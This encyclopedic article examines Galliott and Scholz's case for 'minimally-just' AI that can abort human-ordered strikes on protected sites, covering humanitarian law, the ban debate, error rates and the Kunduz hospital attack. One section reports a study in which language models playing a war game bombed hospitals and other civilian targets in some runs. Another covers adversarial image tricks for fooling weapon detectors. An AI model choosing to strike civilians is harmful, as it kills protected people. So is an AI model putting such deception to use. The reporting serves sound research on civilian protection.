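# Galliott and Scholz's "The Case for Ethical AI in the Military"

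## The chapter, its authors and the law it relies on

*The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (2020), by Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, is a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*. Galliott is an Australian ethicist who works on military technology, and Scholz is a defence scientist. They oppose a ban on artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons and propose what they call "minimally-just" AI. In earlier work they had described this as software inside a weapon that can never start an attack but can stop one that humans have ordered if it unexpectedly detects a marked hospital, a surrendering soldier or something else that the law protects.

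Galliott and Scholz's chapter is part of a long dispute over autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition, has pressed governments for a treaty against these weapons, similar to the treaties on chemical weapons and cluster munitions. Galliott and Scholz wrote against that campaign.

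Oxford University Press published the chapter on 9 July 2020 as number 36 of 44 in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020), in a closing part called "Cases and Applications". The publisher's web page lists Galliott first, while the handbook's contents list has Scholz first and puts the chapter on pages 685 to 702. In their *Editors' Preface*, Dubber, Pasquale and Das (2020) wanted each chapter to give an "original, critical, and accessible account of the current state of debate", but also welcomed "ideas-driven contributions". Galliott and Scholz's chapter leans towards the latter, as its section "Why Banning Weaponized AI Is a Bad Idea" shows. No other chapter title in the handbook mentions the military, so there is no companion piece that argues for a ban.

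The publisher charges for the full chapter, but the abstract and section headings are free to read. Galliott and Scholz argue the central idea at length in a 2018 article, which is also free.

In the abstract, Galliott and Scholz say that AI's military promise is growing, and they connect this with advances in robotics and in neural networks, software that learns patterns from examples. They expect AI to matter in every part of armed conflict, from intelligence and surveillance to the use of lethal force in attack and defence. They conclude that AI is "less of a weapon than it is a military enabler". They say the public still associates AI with killer robots because academics, business people and politicians have publicised fears of an approaching "singularity", when machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence, and of a world war set off by AI.

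The abstract then lists the chapter's topics: what counts as militarised AI, what justifies its use given the limits of deep learning, its moral advantages and risks, and how armed forces may in future plan, train and fight. "Ethical AI" in the title means AI that brings humanitarian benefits, and the authors divide it into minimally-just and maximally-just versions.

If AI is an enabler, a general component like radio, then a ban on "AI in weapons" would also prohibit software whose only function is to hold fire. The enabler claim is a weaker argument against a narrower treaty that covers only weapons that choose human targets by themselves.

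### The authors and their interests

When the chapter appeared, Galliott directed the Values in Defence & Security Technology Group at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, which teaches at the Australian Defence Force Academy. He also held fellowships at the Modern War Institute at West Point and at an Oxford research centre. He is a former Royal Australian Navy officer.

According to Computerworld's *Killer robot campaign defector to 'embed ethics' in autonomous weapons*, Galliott signed an open letter for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons and vocally supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots until a "radical change in opinion" in 2015. He told the magazine that a ban was never going to happen, and that working directly with the people who build the technology would "drive a better humanitarian outcome". He also regretted contributing to what he now called fearmongering.

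Scholz trained as an electrical engineer and has published on signal processing, AI and human decision-making. In 2018 he was chief scientist of the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre and led a research initiative on trusted autonomous systems at the Australian defence department's science organisation. By 2020 he was the centre's chief executive.

That centre is a non-profit company that develops military autonomy and began work in mid-2018. Scholz (2021), in *Current Initiatives & Opportunities*, wrote that its purpose was to "pull forward game-changing technologies" for the Australian Defence Force. The Commonwealth and Queensland governments funded it, and the armed forces also gave it money directly. The federal share was A$50 million over seven years, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *First Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems formed*. The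 founding members included the arms manufacturer BAE Systems Australia and the Department of Defence.

Scholz's centre also paid for much of Galliott's research. In March 2019 the University of Queensland's *Ethics meet machines in Australian-first* (2019) announced that Galliott and the lawyer Rain Liivoja would lead a five-year, A$9 million study of how to build ethics and law into autonomous defence systems. The centre backed the study, and the two universities put in A$3.5 million of the total. According to Computerworld, the study would explore, among other things, teaching AI to recognise ambulances and hospitals and alert soldiers to them, which is close to what Galliott and Scholz propose for weapons.

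One author ran an organisation that builds autonomous systems for the military, and the other led a programme it funded. A treaty against AI in weapons could have ruled out part of the centre's work. The chapter therefore comes from inside the defence establishment, and its factual claims about what the technology can do need support from people with less at stake. These ties don't settle whether the argument is sound, and Galliott changed his mind two years before the government announced the centre.

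### From conference paper to chapter

The text's history spans about two years. In 2018 Scholz and Galliott presented a paper, "AI in Weapons: the moral imperative for minimally-just autonomy", at a conference on science for land forces in Adelaide. Christopher Pyne, an Australian government minister, opened the event on 5 September with a speech, *International Conference on Science and Innovation for Land Power* (2018). The handbook's editors had begun to approach contributors that summer.

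Galliott and Scholz (2018), *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, followed in the Winter 2018 issue of the *Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs*, a journal of the United States Air Force's university. The article has nearly the same title as the Adelaide conference paper, but lists Galliott first. The two probably share wording, because Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021), in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, cite the Adelaide paper for a sentence about machines carrying out "value-laden decisions" that appears almost word for word in the article. In July 2019 a digest of Taiwan's defence ministry printed a Chinese translation, Galliott and Scholz (2019), *人工智慧武器化的道德議題* (roughly, "Moral issues in weaponising artificial intelligence").

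The chapter came next. The table lists the chapter's main parts in order, each beside the closest heading in the article. "MinAI" is the authors' abbreviation for minimally-just AI.

| Chapter, 2020 | Nearest heading in the article, 2018 |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Introduction |
| Why Banning Weaponized AI Is a Bad Idea | None, though the introduction argues against a ban |
| The Ethical AI Spectrum | The Ethical Machine Spectrum |
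| The Technical Feasibility of MinAI | None, though a passage on deceiving image recognition bears on it |
| A Code for MinAI | None |
| Potential Consequences of MinAI | None |
| Conclusion | Conclusion |

The chapter keeps the article's spectrum with one word changed. At one end is minimally-just AI, and at the other is maximally-just AI (MaxAI), a machine that would reason about everything ethics and law permit, forbid or require, including when to use lethal force. The chapter's code, which consists of a mission statement and fourteen guidelines, appears to be new, as nothing in the article resembles it.

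The section on consequences also appears to be new, and one of its two sub-headings is "Complacency and Responsibility Transfer". The authors had already worried in the article that operators who rely on a machine for hard decisions may lose their own moral skill, but they raised this as an objection to more ambitious and less explainable systems. The chapter lists it among the consequences of MinAI itself. The other sub-heading concerns denying surrender technology to combatants, which the article does not discuss.

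Three of the article's headings have no counterpart in the chapter: those on minimally-just AI as a way of "hedging one's bets" against more ambitious designs, implementation through legal review of weapons, and enemy countermeasures. The chapter may cover the same material under other headings.

The headings also match the abstract only loosely. According to the abstract, the chapter discusses what militarised AI is and how forces will plan and fight, but no main heading covers either subject. Oxford University Press's Canadian catalogue has what looks like an early contents list, in which chapter 36 is titled "Military" and Galliott is its sole author. Perhaps the abstract still follows the outline of a broader survey, planned before Scholz joined and the chapter became a case for one proposal, but that is a guess.

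Galliott and Scholz returned to the theme twice more. "Ethical Weapons: A Case for AI in Weapons", by Scholz, Dale Lambert, Robert Bolia and Galliott, appeared in September 2020 in *Moral Responsibility in Twenty-First-Century Warfare*, edited by Roach and Eckert (2020). In 2021 Scholz and Galliott published "The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons" in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Oxford University Press), which Galliott co-edited.

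### The rules of war behind the argument

Minimally-just AI is meant to enforce a small part of international humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict. IHL limits how wars are fought and binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. Its main treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocol I of 1977. Australia has ratified the Protocol, and the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law without having ratified it.

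The basic rule is distinction. Those who plan or carry out an attack must distinguish combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and may direct the attack only at combatants and military objectives. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons began with this rule. Supporters of a ban have often argued that machines cannot make the distinction and are therefore inherently unlawful. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, point out that this argument is weak because it no longer applies once a machine can tell civilians from combatants, and the weapon then begins to look acceptable. Galliott and Scholz, by contrast, want to use machines' ability to recognise such differences to prevent unlawful attacks.

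Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. An attack is forbidden if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. There is no formula for this comparison, so a commander has to judge the military value of a bridge on a given day and weigh it against the likely harm to people nearby. A camera cannot identify that value the way it can identify a red cross on a white background. Galliott and Scholz in 2018 therefore counted proportionality among the matters that make a maximally-just machine hard to build, and left it out of the minimally-just one.

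Article 57 of the Protocol also requires those responsible to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the attack would be disproportionate. A weapon that aborts its strike when it detects a protected symbol would automatically do, at the last moment, part of what the law already requires of people.

The law gives some people and places special protection, which emblems can mark. Medical units may display a red cross, red crescent or red crystal on a white ground. A hospital is protected with or without the emblem, but can lose that protection if a party uses the building for acts harmful to the enemy. In practice the emblems often fail. Devitt and colleagues describe air strikes on hospitals in Afghanistan and Yemen whose staff had reported their locations to the military forces, and whose sites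 were on the lists of places not to strike. Darkness, dust and cloud hide emblems. Many pilots also aim with infrared equipment, which registers heat and may not show a coloured marking at all. Medical teams also work in tents and borrowed buildings. These failures matter for the proposal because software that looks for emblems through the weapon's own sensor will miss any that the sensor cannot detect.

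A fighter can also become protected by being *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". The term covers anyone who has been captured by the enemy, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. The protection lasts only as long as the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Galliott and Scholz refer to "sites that are hors de combat", but in law the term applies to persons. The error matters a little, because a person's status can change within seconds and a building's rarely does. To recognise surrender, software would have to interpret behaviour, such as a man putting down a rifle and raising his hands, whereas it may need only a symbol or a map reference to recognise a hospital.

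All these protections can be abused. Perfidy is the crime of feigning a protected status in order to kill, injure or capture an enemy who respects it, as when soldiers wave a white flag and then open fire on those who come to accept their surrender. Camouflage and decoys are lawful because they do not exploit the enemy's obedience to the law. Galliott and Scholz foresee that combatants might display something like a red cross to make a weapon call off a lawful strike, and they class this as perfidy under Article 37 of the Protocol. But Article 37 does not cover a false emblem that merely protects an ammunition store from bombing, because nobody is killed, injured or captured by it. That use is still unlawful under Article 38, which forbids improper use of the emblem.

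Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". Each state carries out this review itself, and the treaty does not prescribe a method. An official commentary from 1987 extends the duty to existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. Galliott and Scholz infer that fitting minimally-just AI to a missile already in service would require a new review. They also see a difficulty for reviewers, who customarily examine a weapon's technical performance and assume that humans will decide when to use it. A missile that can reject a target takes over part of that decision, so a review that measured only its range and accuracy would miss the change.

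## The case against a ban and for minimally-just AI

Weapons that armed forces lawfully own still hit hospitals and passenger trains, and Galliott and Scholz build their case against a ban on that fact. In their 2018 article the argument has four steps:

1. Conventional weapons already strike protected people and places.
2. AI inside a weapon could prevent some of these strikes.
3. A ban on all AI in weapons would rule out that remedy.
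4. Such a ban would therefore cost lives.

Galliott and Scholz state the conclusion more cautiously, writing that a ban "may prevent the development of solutions to current humanitarian crises". They ask why a missile with an advanced seeker, the sensor that guides it to its target, could not recognise a red cross and abort. They also suggest programming weapons with the locations of hospitals, schools and religious sites.

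Some of Galliott and Scholz's examples of present harm support their argument better than others. Several are crimes far from any battlefield, such as a killing with a handgun stolen from a police officer, or a driver running down pedestrians. The military examples include a missile hitting a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses it. Software that looks for emblems might have stopped the missile, but it would not have protected the train, because passenger trains carry no emblem.

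### What campaigners asked for

Galliott and Scholz based their account of the campaign's aims on an open letter of 2 November 2017 from Australian researchers to Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister. The researchers urged the government in *An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2017) to take "a firm global stand against weaponizing AI". Galliott and Scholz quoted this passage and a later one about machines deciding who lives and dies. They concluded that the campaigners apparently wanted "a complete ban on AI in weapons".

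Galliott and Scholz left out the sentence immediately after the first passage. In it, the researchers objected to lethal autonomous weapons, which take away "meaningful human control" over selecting legitimate targets and using lethal force. They then asked Australia to support a ban on these weapons at a United Nations conference. Earlier in the letter, they had listed the military, alongside medicine and education, among the fields already using AI, and they raised no objection to it. Galliott and Scholz attribute the letter to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, but its signatories, 122 of them according to UNSW (2017), wrote as members of the AI research community.

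Canadian researchers sent a similar letter to their own government at the same time. In its summary, the University of Ottawa said that a stand against "weaponizing AI" meant a ban on AI systems that would remove meaningful human control over targets and lethal force.

So the third step fails against what these researchers wanted. In a minimally-just weapon, people choose the target and order the attack, and the software can only call it off. The treaty the researchers requested would not have applied to such a weapon. Their title did make the misreading easy. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), which takes the military as its case study, complains that most critics target "AI", a term that covers many kinds of systems with different tasks and limits, and this complaint applies to both sides here.

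According to Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, groups such as Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots first pressed for a total ban on autonomous weapons, then for a ban on offensive ones only, and later for a requirement of meaningful human control. Even the total ban would have covered only autonomous weapons, not every weapon that uses AI.

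The demands of 2026 are narrower still. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit humanitarian worker writing on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, says that AI as such is not the enemy. Owuamanam calls for a treaty under which states would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot reliably predict or control, ban any autonomous system designed to target human beings, and strictly regulate the rest. Owuamanam counts more than 120 states in favour of a treaty, and wanted negotiations to open at the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the United Nations treaty under which governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

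A weapon that strikes only what humans have selected would fall outside the prohibitions that Owuamanam wants. Galliott and Scholz obscure this point when they write that "an autonomous weapon system equipped with AI" might intervene to save lives. If someone fitted their software to a weapon that chose its own human targets, the treaty would forbid that weapon because of how it selects people, not because it can hold fire. Their argument is still useful advice for the treaty's drafters, who should define the forbidden weapons by what they do, not by whether they contain AI.

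Galliott and Scholz also accuse disarmament campaigns of a long-standing disdain for simple technical fixes, citing the campaigns against nuclear weapons and landmines. The United States, they note, never ratified the treaty banning anti-personnel mines and sought a technological solution instead. They do disagree with their opponents over whether to improve a dangerous weapon or give it up. But a state doesn't have to choose between the two in this case, since it could ban machines that select human targets and still put emblem detectors in its missiles.

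### How civilians come to be hit

The claim that AI could prevent some unlawful or mistaken strikes has better support. Much of it comes from Larry Lewis, a research director at CNA, an American non-profit that analyses military operations. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski 2022) draws on CNA's analyses of about 2,000 incidents in countries including Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. The analysts used military records and, where they could, information from the press and civil society groups.

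Lewis and Ilachinski report that in about half the cases where American soldiers killed civilians in Afghanistan, the soldiers had attacked them after mistaking them for fighters. Commanders had assumed that civilians died because they were near a legitimate target. Sometimes soldiers made this mistake by misreading a person's appearance or behaviour. In other cases they attached correct intelligence to the wrong person or vehicle, for instance when a drone crew following a fighter's car lost track of which car it was.

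The remaining deaths were collateral damage, in which an attack on a real target also harms bystanders. Attackers had foreseen few of these deaths. In the other cases, they overlooked people inside a building, someone walked into the area at the last moment, or the weapon missed or set off a second explosion.

Devitt and colleagues, including Lewis and Scholz, write that "the vast majority" of more than 2,000 recorded incidents came from human error. In a minority, commanders had knowingly accepted harm to civilians. The finding is based largely on operations by the United States and its allies, whose forces say they try to obey the law. Software that blocks fire would do little to stop an army that bombs hospitals on purpose, because that army could leave it out or switch it off.

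Minimally-just AI also would not catch every human error. CNA (2018) described American forces who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, a sniper who shot a farmer in a ditch, and a helicopter crew who fired on a convoy carrying women and children. None of these people was under a red cross or trying to surrender. Neither were the ten civilians killed in the drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. According to RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022), the military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter and did not see children who were outside the frame of the drone's video.

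Lewis and Ilachinski propose four uses of AI as starting points:

- detecting people who move into the target area
- comparing recent images with those behind the original damage estimate
- noticing that a tracked vehicle is no longer the same vehicle
- recognising protected symbols

Only the last closely matches Galliott and Scholz's proposal. In Lewis and Ilachinski's version, the software warns the operator or the chain of command and leaves the decision to them.

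One argument, however, supports putting the check inside the weapon. Lewis and Ilachinski identify people wandering into the target area as a leading cause of civilian harm in recent American operations. Drone operators often zoom in just before a strike, and by the time they notice a newcomer it may be too late to abort or steer the missile away. Software in the missile's seeker could keep checking the target area after a human no longer has time to react. To help in these cases, it would have to recognise ordinary people as well as emblems, a much larger task than the one Galliott and Scholz describe.

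In its later summary, *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, CNA sorted the causes of civilian harm into twelve pathways and judged that AI could at least partly reduce the harm from each. Some advocates for civilians are also hopeful. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict said that AI might help armed forces improve their record on civilian harm, provided that humans stay accountable.

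These findings make the second step plausible, but they don't establish the last one, that a ban would lead to more deaths, because armed forces would also have to want the software. Lewis and Ilachinski wrote that they did not see militaries anywhere seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians. Cheaper measures that don't use AI also reduce civilian harm. After commanders in Afghanistan changed their rules for air strikes and checkpoints, among other things, civilian harm fell by 20 percent within a year. The lives lost because of even the broadest ban would therefore be those that the software would save beyond such measures, in armies that chose to install it. Galliott and Scholz do not estimate that number or compare it with the number of lives that a ban on autonomous weapons might save.

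### Minimally-just and maximally-just AI

A maximally-just machine (MaxAI) can conclude that it ought to kill. Galliott and Scholz count this as an advantage, because the machine would carry out a morally required strike even if the engineers who built one of its parts had not foreseen the need for the strike.

A minimally-just machine (MinAI) deals only with what is forbidden. Humans choose the target and give the order. The software checks the target area for protected symbols and locations, signs of surrender (including beacons), and people who are out of the fight. If it unexpectedly detects any of these, it abandons the order and follows a preset fail-safe instruction.

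Galliott and Scholz's example of MaxAI is the ethical governor, a prototype by the roboticist Ronald Arkin. In the robot's software, a tactical reasoning engine proposes a lethal action, and a constraint interpreter checks the proposal against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are a force's orders on when it may fire. Arkin expressed these rules in formal logic, including deontic logic, which deals with obligation and permission. The governor is meant to allow only ethically permissible behaviour.

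Both designs can therefore veto an attack. The governor vets a machine's own proposals, whereas MinAI vets only human orders.

| | MinAI | MaxAI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the attack | Humans | The machine can propose it |
| Question the software answers | Is something protected there that nobody expected? | Do law and ethics permit, forbid or require this attack? |
| Rules | A short, fixed list | The laws of war and rules of engagement, including proportionality |
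| Possible errors | Missing something protected; cancelling a lawful attack | The same errors, and starting an unlawful attack |

Galliott and Scholz prefer MinAI partly because it leaves less to interpret. A rule against striking a red cross requires no weighing, whereas proportionality does. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the governor's main difficulty arises before it applies any rule, when the robot has to classify the people in front of it. A captured soldier is protected and a civilian who joins the fighting is not, and even humans struggle to tell who is who when fighters wear no uniform. MinAI has a smaller version of this problem because, even with fixed rules, the software must judge whether a shape is a red cross or a gesture is a surrender.

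A stronger reason to prefer MinAI is that it leaves less room for fatal error. A MinAI weapon cannot pick a new target, so if its software fails, the strike that humans ordered either goes ahead or stops. If the software fails to recognise a hospital, the outcome is no worse than with the same missile today, unless its users have grown careless. People can also die if the software wrongly cancels a strike, such as one ordered to rescue soldiers under fire. A MaxAI weapon could also settle a conflict between interests wrongly and attack people whom no human meant to harm.

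They also argue that MinAI stays closer to human moral agency. In their view, no machine will bear moral responsibility in the near term, but a machine can carry out a value judgement that its designers made in advance. If a MinAI weapon aborts, investigators can trace the decision to an item on a list and to the people who put it there. With MaxAI, a long chain of machine reasoning lies between the designers and the result. Finally, they say MinAI needs only "technology that already exists" and leaves the military's normal targeting procedures to manage the risks.

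For these reasons Galliott and Scholz call the development of MaxAI "supererogatory", which in philosophy means good but beyond what duty requires, like running into a burning house to save a stranger. But they add that MaxAI might turn out to be unethical, and an unethical act cannot be supererogatory. Presumably they mean that MaxAI would be welcome if it worked but that nobody is obliged to build it.

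Galliott and Scholz's claim for MinAI also varies in strength. They call it a "moral imperative" in the article's subtitle and again when they discuss countermeasures, but where they compare it with MaxAI they write that we are "ethically justified" in developing it, which makes it permissible but not a duty. To show that it is a duty, they need the argument that armed forces ought to use a cheap and available device if it would spare protected people. But by the same reasoning, MaxAI would stop being optional and become a duty as soon as it worked reliably and saved more people.

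### The bet on slow progress

In 2018 Galliott and Scholz answered a possible objection under the heading "Hedging One's Bets", that money should go straight to MaxAI because AI is improving so fast. They replied that MaxAI was "a distant goal" and gave several technical reasons.

Programs had beaten the best human players at Go and poker, but in controlled settings. In open settings, the chatbot Tay had picked up sexual and racial abuse from users, leading Microsoft to withdraw it, and self-driving cars had crashed. Neural networks could not match human reasoning on roads or in war zones, or easily keep track of how they reached a result. The computers needed for general AI might be too large or too expensive for a disposable weapon that has to work without a radio link, and no one could count on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards smaller and cheaper computing power, to solve that.

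Much of this is now outdated. Spiegel observed in 2024 that Moore's law had held for sixty years, and that progress in AI also depended on better algorithms. Language models can now read a description of an open-ended situation, compare options and write reasons for choosing one, although those reasons may not be what produced the choice.

Armed forces are buying language models for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American contracts that include Thunderforge, a project to use these models to draft operational plans and propose courses of action under human oversight. A model that advises a headquarters doesn't have to fit inside a missile, so the limit on size matters only for a weapon that must reason on its own.

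Drinkall also tested how such models choose targets. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 each played out an imaginary air conflict 30 times, controlling six fictional states for 14 turns in each run. Each state could take up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30, which ranged from sending diplomatic messages to bombing a hospital. LLaMA-3.1 attacked plainly civilian targets in about two-thirds of its runs, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate the deaths from each type of strike on civilian or dual-use targets. The average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

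These models are old by late-2026 standards, and Drinkall used them without adapting them for military use, so the rates do not predict what a current or specialised system would do. The kinds of target are more informative, because the menu identified each target's type and a simple filter against hospitals, refugee camps and the three other civilian categories would have blocked every civilian strike. MinAI relies on the same sort of rule, though a real weapon would first have to recognise that a target was a hospital.

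No such filter would work for dual-use targets such as bridges, ports and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The models struck these targets about 15 to 17 times per run, with no significant difference between models. Whether such a strike is lawful depends on proportionality, so Drinkall treats them all as a legal grey zone and does not mark them as right or wrong.

Better models alone will not remove that difficulty. Spiegel argues that ethics has no single consistent theory to program, and that formal models of duty, virtue and consequences can contradict one another when engineers combine them. A state that wanted to certify a MaxAI weapon would have no agreed correct answers on proportionality to test it against.

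## How the weapon would work, fail and be governed

In Galliott and Scholz's 2018 design for a MinAI weapon, people choose the target through the normal military process and send its details to the weapon. The weapon's sensor then observes the area the strike would affect. If the software detects something protected there that people did not expect when they chose the target, it follows the fail-safe instruction instead of the order, and the system logs the event for later review.

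Galliott and Scholz don't specify the fail-safe instruction. A drone can fly home, but a falling bomb can't, so its designers would have to choose whether to steer it to open ground, disarm it or break it up in the air. An ordinary cannon shell can do none of these things, so for guns the check would have to happen before firing, in the aiming system.

An emblem stops the weapon only if it is "unexpected", so people have the final say. Suppose intelligence officers know that the enemy has painted a red cross on an ammunition store, or that fighters are shooting from a hospital, which can lose its protection as a result. The officers can decide beforehand that the attack is lawful, and the weapon will not abort when it detects the emblem. Without this exception, an enemy could stop an attack by painting a red cross on the target. But the weapon will also carry on if the officers are mistaken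 or lying. A commander who wants to bomb a working hospital only has to list its emblem as expected. The log would therefore be much more useful if it also recorded who approved each exception.

### Trials and errors

Devitt and colleagues tested the recognition step with Faster R-CNN, a widely used vision program that draws a labeled box around each object it detects. In video of a mobile military hospital, it marked tents, trucks and the red crosses on them. Simple rules can then combine the labels. For example, if the box around a red cross lies inside the box around a tent, the cross is probably on the tent.

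Two companies, Cyborg Dynamics Engineering and Skyborne Technologies, ran trials on recognising surrender for Scholz's research centre. The published examples show a person with a white flag and another with hands behind their head, neither in uniform, and two people with raised hands and a rifle lying apart from them. Devitt and colleagues suggest that software could also track a sequence in which someone holds a gun, drops it and raises their hands. That would be better evidence than a single frame, since people also raise their hands to wave or climb.

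Devitt and colleagues give no error rates for these trials. Their pictures show that the software can recognise an emblem or a gesture, but not how often it misses one or detects one that isn't there. The surrender images are also greatly magnified, and a missile may have only a few seconds to scan a distant figure.

In an appendix, they work through the eight combinations of what is really in the target area, what the operator believes and what the software reports. These reduce to four outcomes:

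| In the target area | Who thinks it is protected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Something protected | Operator, software or both | No attack, and protection works |
| Something protected | Neither | The strike hits it |
| A military target with no protection | Operator, software or both | A lawful strike does not happen |
| A military target with no protection | Neither | The strike goes ahead |

Either the operator or the software can stop the attack, so a protected site is hit only if both fail to recognise it. Devitt and colleagues therefore call the software a safety net that takes nothing away from what a human would do. The safety net works best if the operator and the software make different mistakes. If darkness hides an emblem from both, the second check adds little. Devitt and colleagues also call the last outcome lawful, although a strike on a military target can still cause disproportionate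 harm to civilians nearby.

Devitt and colleagues expect the software to call off few lawful strikes by mistake, but that may be too hopeful. Suppose an air force plans 100,000 strikes, of which 100 are wrongly aimed at protected sites and the rest are lawful. If the software recognises 90 percent of protected sites and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of lawful targets, it would call off 90 of the wrongly aimed strikes and 999 lawful ones.

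- It stops 90 of the 100 wrongful strikes and misses 10.
- It also stops 999 of the 99,900 lawful strikes.

Protected sites are so rare among the targets that only about one abort in twelve is correct, even though the detector correctly identifies 99 percent of lawful targets. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 percent, or one in 1,110 lawful strikes, for correct aborts to equal false ones.

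Whether sparing 90 sites justifies losing 999 strikes depends on what those strikes were for. Crews could carry out many of them after checking the target again, but a delayed strike would often come too late to rescue soldiers under fire. Crews who learned that eleven aborts in twelve were false would also be tempted to switch the software off.

*Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that it is hard to see how anyone could direct a significantly unreliable or unpredictable weapon at a specific military objective, as the law requires. This objection has less force against MinAI, because people have already directed the weapon.

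### The Kunduz hospital

The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, is the kind of mistake that MinAI is supposed to prevent. On 3 October 2015 an AC-130U gunship, which circles its target and fires cannon at it, attacked the trauma centre of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). According to CENTCOM (2016), the American military command for the region, the intended target was an insurgent-held site about 400 metres away, and nobody in the aircraft or on the ground team knew that the crew was firing on a medical facility. CENTCOM counted at least 30 deaths in a summary memo, and MSF (2016) counted 42, including 14 of its staff.

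The gunship had dodged a missile on the way, which threw off its targeting sensors. KSL reported that the coordinates then led the crew to an open field, so they looked for a building that matched the ground commander's description and chose the hospital. When the aircraft's computer later found the right place, they ignored it. According to *Aircrew Had Doubts in Kunduz Airstrike; Ground Team Said 'Engage'* (2016), they circled for more than an hour and repeatedly asked the ground team for confirmation, although the team's air controller could not see the building. The crew then fired on the hospital for 30 minutes.

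Accounts of the hospital's markings conflict. Devitt and colleagues write that it displayed a red crescent. MSF (2015) based its internal review on staff debriefings, satellite images, emails and phone records. Citing that review, IBTimes UK's *Kunduz bombing* reported that staff had placed two MSF flags on the roof in addition to one at the entrance. According to KSL, the military investigation found that the roof had no markings identifying it as a protected medical site. MSF and the investigators could both be right, because MSF's flag carries the charity's own logo, which is not one of the emblems in the Geneva Conventions. Neither of these accounts mentions a red crescent, so Devitt and colleagues are probably mistaken. CENTCOM's public release does not discuss markings.

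According to The Washington Times (2015), the crew saw no markings in the dark, and the flag lay flat on the roof. A cloth on a roof is often about as warm as the roof, so an infrared sensor would have been little help, and emblem-recognition software would probably have found no emblem either.

A stored list of protected locations would have been more useful. The hospital was on the American no-strike list, but planners left the list out of the operation's plan (The Washington Times, 2016). The gunship also took off 69 minutes early, without time to load more data. Before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to the American base at Bagram. If a person or program had compared those coordinates with the list, the mistake would have been obvious.

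Galliott and Scholz's proposal includes protected locations, so a MinAI system loaded with the no-strike list could have blocked the attack at Kunduz. An ordinary database could also have flagged the site, and the military chose roughly that remedy. CENTCOM says aircraft systems now come pre-loaded with the list. The Kunduz case therefore supports the simplest part of the proposal, which hardly needs AI, and offers little support for emblem recognition.

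Communication also failed. MSF staff began calling American officials at about 2:19 a.m., and the ground commander stopped the attack at about 2:38, after the message had passed through several levels of command. Devitt and colleagues propose a network that could shorten such delays. Hospitals and aid convoys would use an open standard called Whiteflag to send digital signs of protection to armed forces, and even to weapons. The messages would go on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Hospitals at risk of deliberate bombing could encrypt their messages and choose who receives them. Whiteflag had reached level 5 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, so it worked in tests but still needed operational trials.

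### Deception, legal review and shared data

Galliott and Scholz expect enemies to interfere with MinAI and discuss two ways they might do it. The first is to damage or degrade the weapon's seeker. Galliott and Scholz reply that a target that defends itself this way is not behaving like a humanitarian site, so the weapon does not need MinAI there. This assumes that whoever attacks the seeker is the target. But a unit that jams every incoming missile over a town may also blind one that is heading for the town's clinic by mistake.

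The other is deception, such as a false red cross on a military building. Galliott and Scholz point out that investigators could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that wide-area surveillance might detect later attempts because the emblem is so distinctive. Once planners know about a false emblem, they can program the weapon to account for it. Devitt and colleagues add that good software would detect a red cross on something shaped like a tank. These replies are reasonable for a trick that the enemy repeats, but a new false emblem on an ordinary building might still work the first time.

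Deception can also exploit the software. Small changes to an image, which people overlook or take for wear, can cause a neural network to mislabel it. An enemy might in principle use such changes to hide a real emblem from the weapon, or to make it detect one that people cannot see. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers altered stop signs and a classifier labelled every one as a speed-limit sign. The researchers had cropped the images by hand, so the classifier did not have to find the sign in the scene. A second team used a detector, which has to find the sign before labelling it, and it recognised the altered signs every time.

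Galliott and Scholz conclude that it is hard to imagine one trick that would defeat a detector from every angle and distance and in every light, but they call for more research. The second team also qualified its finding, including "(Currently)" in the title of its paper, *Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs*.

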